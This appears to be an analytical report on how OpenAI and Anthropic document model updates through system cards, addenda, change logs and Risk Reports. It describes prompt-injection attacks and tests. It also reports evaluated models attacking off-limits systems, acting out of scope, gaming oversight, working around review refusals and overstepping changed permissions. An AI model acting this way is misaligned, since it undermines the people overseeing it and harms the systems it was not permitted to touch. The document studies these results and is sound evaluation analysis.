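Codex-Max's hacking ability is one possible reason it got more than an addendum. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its risk tests, found that the model fell short of High capability in cybersecurity but still recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. But this does not explain why the other two models got only addenda, since OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2-Codex described sharp jumps for all three on one of its main cybersecurity tests.

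Each model's origin seems a better explanation. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex are versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so an addendum could build on those models' documents. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), Codex-Max instead came from an update to the company's "foundational reasoning model". It was also the first model OpenAI had trained to continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The GPT-5.1 addendum would have been a poor document to build on because it contained no scores for severe risks.

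The separate card filled that gap with a full set of risk tests, including evaluations by METR and two other outside organisations. The blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* said that one could call this "the secret 'real' GPT-5.1 that matters".

A document's title does not reliably show how much of its content is new. The OpenAI card still refers readers to the safeguards used for GPT-5 for biological risk, while the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum is 21 pages long and has its own tests for severe risks.

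### Tracing one claim about GPT-5.2-Codex

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or code. A programming agent that obeys them might leak the user's code or delete files. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, says in its introduction that it details specialised safety training against such attacks. To assess this training, a reader would want to know how OpenAI tested it, what the result was, and which other safeguards protect users if it fails.

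The addendum covers the other safeguards. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, where it has no network access and can edit files only in the current project. Users can loosen these limits. But the addendum has no section on training against prompt injection and gives no test result.

The GPT-5.2 update, which the addendum supplements, does include prompt-injection tests, in which attackers hide instructions in simulated emails and in the output of other tools. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.978 on the email test and 0.996 on the tool-output test. These results are for a different model, outside the coding environment. OpenAI also cautions that the test questions come from the same data as the training, so the scores do not show how the model would handle new attacks.

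The method appears in the Codex-Max card. OpenAI trained the model to ignore injected instructions while coding and built a set of attacks for Codex, all of which Codex-Max ignored. Some were meant to make the agent abandon its task, and others to make it do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer.

OpenAI used the same description two months earlier in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the September document for GPT-5-Codex, which scored 0.98 on the test. OpenAI calls the test "new" in both documents.

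None of the four documents contains a test result for GPT-5.2-Codex. A reader who knew where to look could find the method and the safeguards in two of them, but the December addendum doesn't specify which earlier card describes the test.

The missing section may be a copying error. The promise in the introduction appears in almost the same words in the September and November documents, where a section on prompt injection follows. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-5.2-Codex against these attacks and left out the test because an earlier model had already achieved a perfect score. It could also have skipped the test, and readers can't tell which happened.

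The biological safeguards are easier to trace. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum describes OpenAI's biology tests and gives the results, but for protections it mentions only the "corresponding safeguards". The GPT-5.2 update says that these are the ones in the GPT-5 card, so a reader needs three documents to find them. The full history requires a fourth, for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product from which OpenAI also carried over safeguards. Even then, the reader has to assume that the protections described in August were still in use in December.

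### Brevity and its cost

Short addenda make important changes easier to find. The GPT-5.1 addendum was only four pages long, so a reader could find the new models' regressions in a few minutes. In a full card, they would have sat among long passages repeated from the GPT-5 card. Developers might also document fewer updates if each one required a full card.

Addenda save the developer work but make more work for each reader, and some readers will reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.917 on emotional reliance in its own card, but the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum lists that model's score as 0.826 and the new model's as 0.911. The new model therefore looks clearly better or slightly worse, depending on which document supplies the older score. The older model's mental health score also changed, from 0.519 to 0.597, while its scores in the other categories shared by both tables are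 identical to three decimal places. This suggests that OpenAI had revised or rerun only the two newest tests, but the addendum does not mention it.

Repeating everything would not solve this, because developers can copy old text without checking it, as the introduction to the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum suggests. Repeated text can also hide changes. In December, OpenAI reprinted its description of the Codex sandbox almost word for word but no longer called the Windows protection "experimental", a change readers would notice only by comparing the two documents line by line.

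References work better when they are precise. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum refers readers to one base document, names the section that explains the risk tests, and lists what Anthropic did not repeat. This was easier for Anthropic because Opus 4.1 was the first update to Opus 4. A few more addenda might have produced a chain like OpenAI's. OpenAI usually cites a whole card without naming a section, and its titles are inconsistent. The GPT-5.1 document is called a "System Card Addendum" on its cover but is cited as the "GPT-5.1 System Card" in the next document.

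OpenAI documented changes to its hacking tests better. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum lists four earlier cards in which OpenAI changed these tests and gives the month and the change for each. A footnote in the GPT-5.2 update marks two hacking scenarios that OpenAI had fixed since Codex-Max. A similar list for the mental health, emotional reliance and jailbreak tests would have taken a few lines and explained most of the conflicting scores.

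OpenAI still used general references in 2026 but made them somewhat more useful. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the model's safety mitigations as "similar to previous models in this series", then names the main difference, new protections for High capability in cybersecurity. It also explains that there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so readers should compare the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

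## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with parallel versions and an amended card

In 2026 OpenAI faced two documentation problems that its 2025 addenda had barely addressed. From 6 August, two versions of GPT-5.6 were in use at once under the same names. In September, OpenAI repeatedly edited the card for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after publishing it. Readers now had to know which version a product was running and which edition of a card they were reading.

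### From the preview card to the full card

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper alternative; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI first released them on 26 June 2026 to a small group of partners, a limit the US government had asked for. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said it planned to publish an updated card at general release.

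That version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), followed on 9 July. Its introduction does not list what changed from the preview card, so readers have to compare the two. The full card opens with six main points, up from five in the preview. In the added point, OpenAI says that its safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity on Sol than on earlier models. It adds that the safeguards could also interfere with harmless work, so users could retry a prompt on a less capable model. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI tightened these safeguards during the preview or left the point out of the June card.

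Some results did not change. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, Sol's scores are the same in both cards to one decimal place, and so is the average length of its answers. This suggests that OpenAI reprinted the June results. Both cards also report the same amount of automated jailbreak testing, over 700,000 GPU hours, although OpenAI had said in June that it would keep testing during the preview.

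The full card's introduction leaves out the government's request, so readers who want to know how the release happened need the preview card, which was still online on 22 July.

On 3 August, OpenAI updated the web edition of the full card with a passage on GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections and other attacks. The passage begins with the date it was added, which is an improvement on the 2024 o1 card, whose introduction OpenAI changed without giving a date. The PDF of 9 July does not have the passage, so it happens to preserve the original text.

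### Two versions of Sol and Luna at once

On 6 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for workplace tasks, kept the July versions. Someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol in both ChatGPT and Codex was therefore using two different models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguished the versions by month and stated that the new ones did not replace those from July. The documents for the July and August versions therefore applied at the same time, to different products. A customer who followed only OpenAI's API change log, which recorded a new chat-latest snapshot the same day, could easily have missed the 28-page safety document.

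Labelling versions by month is simple and clear, but most tables in the August update have no column for the July versions. OpenAI mainly compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant, which is reasonable because that was the model ChatGPT users were losing. As a result, though, readers have no sound way to compare the two versions of Sol on most kinds of harmful content.

Sol's score on the test for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.973 in the July card to 0.922 in the August update. The model may have become worse, but OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most conversations use, and warns against comparing scores from different cards. Paying users got a slider that makes Sol think for longer, but the update has no safety scores for the higher settings.

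Where OpenAI did include the July version, the differences were small. The score for safe replies rose from 0.943 to 0.954 on the most serious biology requests and fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on a set of artificial hacking requests.

### What OpenAI retested in August

| Area | What OpenAI did | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Retested | Sol worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and sexual content, otherwise similar |
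| Users under 18 | Introduced new tests | No significant difference from GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Long conversations about mental health | Retested | Sol significantly worse on self-harm |
| Jailbreaks | Retested | Similar to recent models |
| Prompt injection | Reported one of two earlier test sets | Sol scored 1.000 |
| Medical answers, factual errors | Retested | Better than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Biology | Ran six of seven tests | High, below Critical |
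| Hacking | Tested near-final checkpoints | High, below Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Skipped | Sol similar to the July version |
| Safeguards and threat models | Referred readers to the July card | Same safeguards |
| Alignment, bias, outside evaluations | Did not mention them | None |

For the safeguards, OpenAI linked to the relevant section of the July card. This is more helpful than its whole-card references of 2025.

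OpenAI gave less support for skipping the self-improvement tests. It wrote that Sol had performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", but did not name them or give scores. The explanation does not mention Luna.

The omission of alignment is harder to justify, because the July card has a long section on it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks. That finding matters less for the August versions, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT, but the July card also has a forecast of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI could have repeated that forecast for the August versions or explained why the old one still applied.

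### The self-harm result

OpenAI tests how its models handle mental health by simulating long conversations with difficult users who respond to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. On self-harm, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.967, the August version of Sol scored 0.901, and Luna scored 0.911. Sol's replies broke the policies three times as often as GPT-5.5 Instant's, 9.9% of the time compared with 3.3%.

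OpenAI described Sol's decline as statistically significant but added that "online experimentation" had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Both results could be correct. Like OpenAI's mental health tests of 2025, the simulations concentrate on hard cases, so they are poor evidence of how often a typical user gets a harmful reply. An online experiment covers ordinary use, where such conversations are rare, so even a threefold increase in failures among the hardest ones might barely affect the total. The online result is therefore weak reassurance about the people most at risk. It would be stronger if OpenAI had stated how many conversations it examined, how it graded them, and how small an increase it could have detected.

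In April 2025, OpenAI had also given favourable user data more weight than an internal warning about its GPT-4o update, and the public learned of the warning only after the update had failed. This time, OpenAI published the unfavourable score on launch day, so outsiders could judge the decision.

OpenAI also chose a demanding comparison for Sol, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. That version was only about six weeks old, but it was the one people were using. Sol would have looked like an improvement on self-harm over either the launch version, which scored 0.839, or the May version, which scored 0.852.

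The columns for these older versions also document two earlier updates after the fact. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant's score on sexual content rose from 0.836 at launch to 0.989 in May. OpenAI's release notes for 28 May, which presumably describe the same update, mention a new response style.

OpenAI was less careful elsewhere in the document. The HealthBench table has only one column for GPT-5.5 Instant, so readers can't tell whether Sol's 15.6-point gain on the professional version of the test is measured against the June model or an older one.

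### Missing biology and hacking tests

The August update appears to contradict itself on biology. In the summary, OpenAI reports that "0 out of 2 evaluations" exceeded the thresholds for Critical, but the table beneath it lists three evaluations. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's safety framework, and it covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the full engineering work without human help.

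The explanation comes seven pages later. OpenAI had not run the third test, in which a model predicts how well altered versions of a virus's protein shell will package their contents. The rating depends on a majority of the three tests, and the new Sol had scored below the threshold on the other two, so the third could not change the rating.

That reasoning is sound, but OpenAI skipped the test on which Sol had come closest to the threshold in July:

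| Test | Threshold | Sol, July | Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which proteins bind | 30% | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 90% | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Predicting how virus shells package | 0.600 | 0.529 | Not run |

The August scores on the other two tests were slightly lower than in July, so a sudden jump on the third was unlikely. A majority rule is a reasonable way to decide a rating, but it was a poor reason to skip the third test, because a score above 0.600 would still have been worth knowing about. OpenAI could also have prevented the confusion by writing in the summary that it had run two of the three tests.

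OpenAI does not explain a similar gap in the hacking section. It lists six tests but gives results for only two, plus exercises on simulated networks. One of the tests without results is VulnLMP, which checks whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. It is the only one of the six with a Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded that the August models were below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. The table for the simulated networks compares the August models with three older ones but leaves out the July versions, so readers need the July card to check that similarity.

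The hacking results also came from "near-final" checkpoints, as they had for o1 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI said it carried them forward because it had added no training meant to improve hacking between those checkpoints and the released models.

### The change log of the Astra card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a change log, which had six entries by 20 October. For some changes, OpenAI also added a dated note to the relevant section.

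The log starts on 9 September with a clarification of what Astra's alignment scores mean. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test based on this kind of exercise. The model must solve a very difficult hacking problem to capture a "flag", a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. With the usual safeguards off and the model thinking as long as it could, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

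Astra's result of zero would mean little if OpenAI had trained the model on similar decoys. The card now says that OpenAI did not build decoy exercises to match this test, although Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also identifies two other tests that OpenAI built after training ended, and says that a zero does not prove Astra would respect every limit.

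The warning was justified. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a different simulation for the same card. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra acted out of scope, such as by attacking open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be, so these rates may overstate how often it would act this way in reality.

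A second entry from 9 September covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI defined a more serious form, "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on this reasoning and undermines the test. OpenAI notes in the section that it called this "undermining evaluation validity" in the previous card. It also added examples and removed a plot comparing metrics "to reduce confusion", but did not explain in the log or the section what the plot showed or how it was confusing.

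On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. The score on the professional version is now 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not give the old figures or describe the mistake, so a reader who sees only the current card cannot tell whether the scores went up or down. Anthropic had handled a correction better in its Opus 4.1 addendum, where a footnote showed how far off the old figure had been.

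OpenAI added an appendix the same day for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The appendix refers readers to the main text of the Astra card for training data and test methods, and to the July GPT-5.6 card for safeguards. It uses the older card for safeguards because OpenAI rated Sol and Luna High in cybersecurity, like their predecessors, rather than Critical like Astra. Astra also has a new system that monitors its tool use for misaligned behaviour, but the appendix does not make clear whether the system covers Sol and Luna.

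The appendix gives a clear reason for one case of carry-forward. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical ability in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Readers can check this reason against the published scores, but they could not check the unnamed "intelligence evaluations" in August.

The third change of 22 September concerns five alignment tests that OpenAI had "slightly updated". It kept the original results in the main text and put new ones in the appendix. The dots appendix, which it added a week later, has more figures for Astra. The card therefore gives two answers to some questions, all at maximum reasoning effort:

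| Measure | Main text | Appendices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol tries to get round a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that checks its commands | 5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol attacks the decoy | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Astra tries to work around a warning | 19% | 17.4% |
| How many times more often GPT-5.6 Sol than Astra fails to mention that its search tool is unavailable | 10 | About 49 |

The last figure follows from failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra. Astra does better than Sol in both sets of results, so the changes don't overturn OpenAI's conclusions. But one reader could honestly cite this card to say that Sol fails ten times as often as Astra, and another to say 49 times. OpenAI does not say what it changed in the tests.

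The entry for 29 September added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, handles recurring work, and can contact the user by text message, email or Slack. Dots use the same Astra model as Codex, so a list of snapshots would not show this change.

OpenAI looked for risks that arise when an agent works for a long time. In one test, it sent each dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded in 100 runs. In another, a dot carried out a series of tasks in which its permissions often changed without the user announcing it. The dot moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. Tests of single tasks would not have shown the rise in moderate violations, which is a good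 argument for supplementing a card when a developer builds a new product on an old model.

The results in the appendix also depend on the software around the model. For dots, OpenAI wrote a separate policy on when to ask the user for approval and gave it higher priority than the equivalent policy in Codex. It revised the policy after testers found weaknesses, then retested selected scenarios. A later change to that policy could make the results out of date even if Astra stayed the same.

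### Whether the earlier text survives

The Astra log is far better than the record for o1. Readers can see when OpenAI edited the card, which section it changed and roughly why. But the log omits the previous wording and numbers. Of the changes to existing material, only the update to the alignment tests left the original results in place.

Someone who quoted Astra's HealthBench scores between 3 and 22 September may have used figures that are no longer in the card, and a colleague checking the quotation would assume a copying error. The publication date does not show which version they used, because the page still gives 3 September, even though OpenAI wrote the appendix on dots almost four weeks later. A precise citation needs the access date and, ideally, a saved copy of the page.

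Outsiders fill part of this gap. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, keeps dated versions of the page for OpenAI's GPT-5 card. It recorded a change between 2 and 5 September 2026, more than a year after the card came out. OpenAI had only replaced some links, including one that now led to a safety overview for Astra, and ConductAtlas rated the change as minor. Automated tracking can preserve old text, but someone still has to check whether a change affects the findings or only the links.

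OpenAI could solve most of this by keeping each edition online. It did something similar for GPT-5.6, keeping the preview card available after the full card came out. For a single corrected number, printing the old value in the log would be enough.

### Why scores from different cards rarely match

Every GPT-5.6 and Astra card repeats the warning from the GPT-5.2 update that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. OpenAI also advises readers not to compare a score in the new table with one that appears only in an earlier card, because its policies, test questions and grading methods change.

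A model's score can change because OpenAI has retrained the model or because it has made the test harder, and only the first kind of change gives users information about the product. A general warning covers both without identifying which applies to a given score, or whether the score has changed at all. GPT-5.5's score on the professional version of HealthBench, for example, is 51.8 in the preview, July and Astra cards.

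The warning can also mislead. In the Astra card, OpenAI stopped labelling versions by month and wrote only "GPT-5.6 Sol", though it had released two models under that name. Given the warning, readers might assume that the column refers to the August version. The numbers suggest otherwise:

| Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | July version | August version | Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
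| Safe replies to the most serious biology requests | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| Predicting how virus shells package | 0.529 | Not run | 0.529 |

OpenAI evidently used the July version, at least for these tests. Someone who had been using Sol in ChatGPT since August would see Astra's scores beside those of a version they had not been using. Restoring the word "July" to the column heading would have made this clear.

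Tests for prompt injection show how soon a series of comparable results can end. In July, OpenAI tested Sol on two sets of attacks. Sol scored 1.000 on the first, which hides instructions in connected services such as email, and 0.910 on the second, which uses stronger attacks through search and other tools. On 3 August, OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the July card. Three days later, the August update still described the stronger attacks, but its table had results only for the first set, and it did not mention GPT-Red. By September, OpenAI had dropped both older sets because recent models scored too high on them, and it relied on GPT-Red and an outside test instead.

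Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The August version of Sol has no comparable published score. It is sensible to replace a test that has become too easy, but running the old and new tests together for one release would let readers relate the results. OpenAI did this in the July card after adding GPT-Red's results on 3 August, but its update three days later no longer let readers make that connection.

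OpenAI had already tried a format that could reduce the problem. In May 2025 it opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that showed test results for several models together, which it intended to update between system cards. A shared table can show how old and new models performed on the same version of a test, but it also needs dates and snapshot names so that readers can follow changes over time. By late November 2026, the front page of *Deployment safety*, the OpenAI site that hosts its system cards, listed individual documents and did not mention the hub.

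### The documents of October and November 2026

The GPT-6 series continued to change that autumn, and OpenAI went back to publishing separate supplements. Its deployment safety page lists these documents for the series, among others:

- *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update*
- *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra*
- *Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update*
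- *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*
- *GPT-6 Cyber System Card*

The titles alone show that OpenAI had no fixed rule for where to document a change. GPT-6 Sol and Luna first appeared in an appendix to the Astra card, then received their own update. GPT-6.1 Terra has a new version number but only an addendum, while GPT-6 Cyber has a full card. The title of the Rosalind supplement does not identify the card it supplements.

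Luna's documentation is the hardest to follow. OpenAI published the first safety results for Luna in the Astra card, followed by the October update and then an addendum to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card". That name could refer to the Astra card's appendix, the October update or a separate document, and readers need to know which one it is to tell which earlier findings the addendum relies on.

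## Anthropic's Risk Reports beside its system cards

OpenAI tied nearly everything it wrote about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to a particular release. Since February 2026, Anthropic has continued to publish a system card with each release, but has assessed catastrophic risk across all its models in a separate Risk Report that comes out on a regular schedule. Each Risk Report covers the whole subject again, which avoids long chains of addenda. But a report can go out of date if Anthropic releases a stronger model before the next one is due, so whether it stays current depends largely on the rules for updating it.

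### The four documents

Anthropic's practice of publishing Risk Reports beside its system cards comes from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In that version, Anthropic dropped the compute-and-time trigger that had applied to Opus 4.1 and added two standing documents alongside the policy and the system cards.

| Document | What it covers | When Anthropic updates it |
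|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Which risks matter, at what thresholds, and what the other documents must contain | When the board approves a change |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy | When Anthropic meets or revises a goal |
| Risk Report | The overall risk from all its models, given the safeguards around them | Every three to six months |
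| System card | The tests of one release | With each release |

The Risk Report grew out of narrower reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own inside an organisation that relies on it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and described the report as practice for future duties under the policy.

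Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the tests relied more on subjective judgement than it liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later it adopted the new policy, under which the main risk assessment follows a schedule instead.

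The Roadmap contains public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments to coordinate on work they might otherwise put off. Under the policy, Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

Readers can check this to some extent, because Anthropic keeps the old wording of its goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, includes the text of 19 February 2026 with its target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. It recorded that it met the goal on 6 October and removed the goal from the Roadmap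 on 19 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can at least compare the result with the original goal. OpenAI's log for the Astra card does not allow such a comparison for the corrected HealthBench scores.

### What a Risk Report must contain

The policy lists four threats that every Risk Report must cover:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
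- It could help a well-resourced team to develop new ones.
- It could carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company that uses it to train its successors.
- It could automate or greatly speed up research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, including AI itself.

For each in-scope model, Anthropic must present its test results and other evidence, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must also judge the remaining risk for each threat and overall, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and say how it will keep monitoring the risk. If Anthropic argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must also analyse those competitors. When that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the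 board.

A system card provides some of the evidence for these judgements. In February, for example, Anthropic took the test results for Opus 4.6 from that model's card and considered them alongside the company's classifiers, access controls and protection of model weights. Such a conclusion can go out of date if either the model or the safeguards change.

Each Risk Report must therefore also cover the period since the previous one. Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily, and how this affected the level of risk. It must also review decisions to use in-scope models internally between reports, changes to the Roadmap, and missed goals.

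The second Risk Report, in August 2026, contained a serious example. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic's February report had listed real-time classifiers among its current protections and rated the risk from known kinds of weapons "very low but not negligible". Its description of the safeguards was therefore incomplete when it was published.

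The look-back requirement led Anthropic to disclose a failure that no one outside the company could easily have found. But the disclosure came about four months after the gap ended. The policy allows this delay, since Anthropic promises to report such departures "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". Its rules for updates between reports apply only to new models, so the public may not learn of a failed safeguard for up to six months.

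### The two bridging rules in version 3.0

Version 3.0 has two rules for keeping the analysis current between reports. One applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the most recent Risk Report. Anthropic must then publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and behaviour affect that report's analysis.

The other rule applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally. Such a model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic must publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of deciding that a model is in scope. Under either rule, it can put the discussion in a system card "or elsewhere".

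The bridging rules address the problem that Anthropic does not release models on the same schedule as its Risk Reports. If it released a much stronger model the day after a report, readers might otherwise wait six months for an updated assessment. Under the rules, they should learn at launch which parts of the report still apply.

Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable, and the policy does not define the phrase. The 2025 policy at least set a numerical threshold. Under version 3.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and Anthropic does not have to publish its reasons for deciding that a release is not significantly more capable. If a model comes out without an updated risk analysis, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made that decision or never considered the question. Staff can report suspected breaches, and an outside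 reviewer checks compliance with the main procedures about once a year but does not assess whether Anthropic's substantive judgements were right.

Whether a newer model counts as more capable also depends on the measure. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

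### What changed in versions 3.3 and 3.4

Anthropic revised the bridging rules on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, and now calls the resulting documents off-cycle updates. Its change log says only that it had refined its approach. Anthropic lists no further change to these rules in the log for version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The text of version 3.4 differs from that of version 3.0 in several ways:

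| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A public release needs an update if it is significantly more capable than | The models in the most recent Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in system cards |
| An internal model needs one if its risks significantly exceed | Those of Anthropic's public models | Those of all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
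| Risks that count for an internal model | All four threats | Misalignment and automated research |
| What Anthropic must publish | How the model affects or changes the Risk Report's analysis | An analysis of the model's relevant risks, for example how it changes earlier analyses |
| Where | A system card or elsewhere | Not specified |
| Deadline for an internal model | 30 days | 30 days |

The new comparison for public releases matters most. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic releases a much stronger model B with a full risk analysis, then a model C that is barely better than B. Version 3.0 would require a separate discussion of C because it is far more capable than A. The revised rule would not, which seems sensible because there would be little new to discuss.

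The revision works less well when progress comes in small steps. If model B is only slightly better than model A, and model C only slightly better than B, neither B nor C needs an off-cycle update as long as its system card analyses its risks. After several such releases, the newest model could be far ahead of anything in the last Risk Report. Version 3.0 would have prevented this because it always required new models to be compared with that report. Scheduled reports limit the gap to six months, but that is a long time at the current pace of progress.

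The wording could also allow a narrow analysis to count. Under the rule for public releases, a model joins the comparison once Anthropic has analysed its risks in chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research. A card that covered only biological risks could therefore raise the threshold for a later model whose main danger was sabotage, though this may just be loose drafting.

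Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to say how a new model affects the last Risk Report, and mentions such a comparison only as an example. A full analysis of the new model's risks may be more informative than a short note on differences, but readers who rely on the last report most need to know how the new model affects it.

Under version 3.0, any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy was in scope and so needed a published discussion within 30 days. Version 3.4 still requires Risk Reports to cover such models, but it is less clear whether the 30-day requirement applies to them, because the off-cycle rule has a separate test that does not mention them.

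Anthropic lists its past policies on one page, with a link to a "redline" (a marked-up copy) for each of versions 3.1 to 3.3. The redline for version 3.3 shows the change, but a reader who sees the word "refines" has little reason to open it.

Version 3.4 also changed which models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 required each report to cover every model publicly available on the day of publication. Anthropic now sets a coverage date up to 30 days earlier, and it may include more recent information but does not commit to covering it completely. Anthropic said the change would make thorough reports easier to produce because staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice.

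Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days allowed between the two. If it takes the maximum six months to publish the next report, readers in mid-February 2027 will still be using one that is complete only up to seven months earlier.

### From the February report to the August report

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is just over 100 pages long and concentrates on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. For known kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry but also weaker safeguards, so it might have posed a danger that Opus 4.6 did not. That comparison would fit poorly in a system card for the newest model. The report also covers less familiar versions, including an Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and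 a government edition of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer, at 186 pages. It opens with a section on changes to the policy since February, including two revised thresholds, so readers can see at the outset that Anthropic did not measure risk against exactly the same standard in the two reports. The section on misalignment is mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

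Model 2 shows the value of a report that does not depend on releases. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has no plans to release the model, so it may never have a system card. Yet it scored 62.8% on the test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, well above both Mythos models. People who read only release documents would not have known that Anthropic was using a model stronger at this task than those it had documented for launch.

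Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August. The rating for automated research rose from "very low" to "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low". The error may come from overlooking the February table or reading the original rating loosely. A table with old and new ratings side by side would help prevent such mistakes. The post also reports a worse rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after the disclosure about the classifiers.

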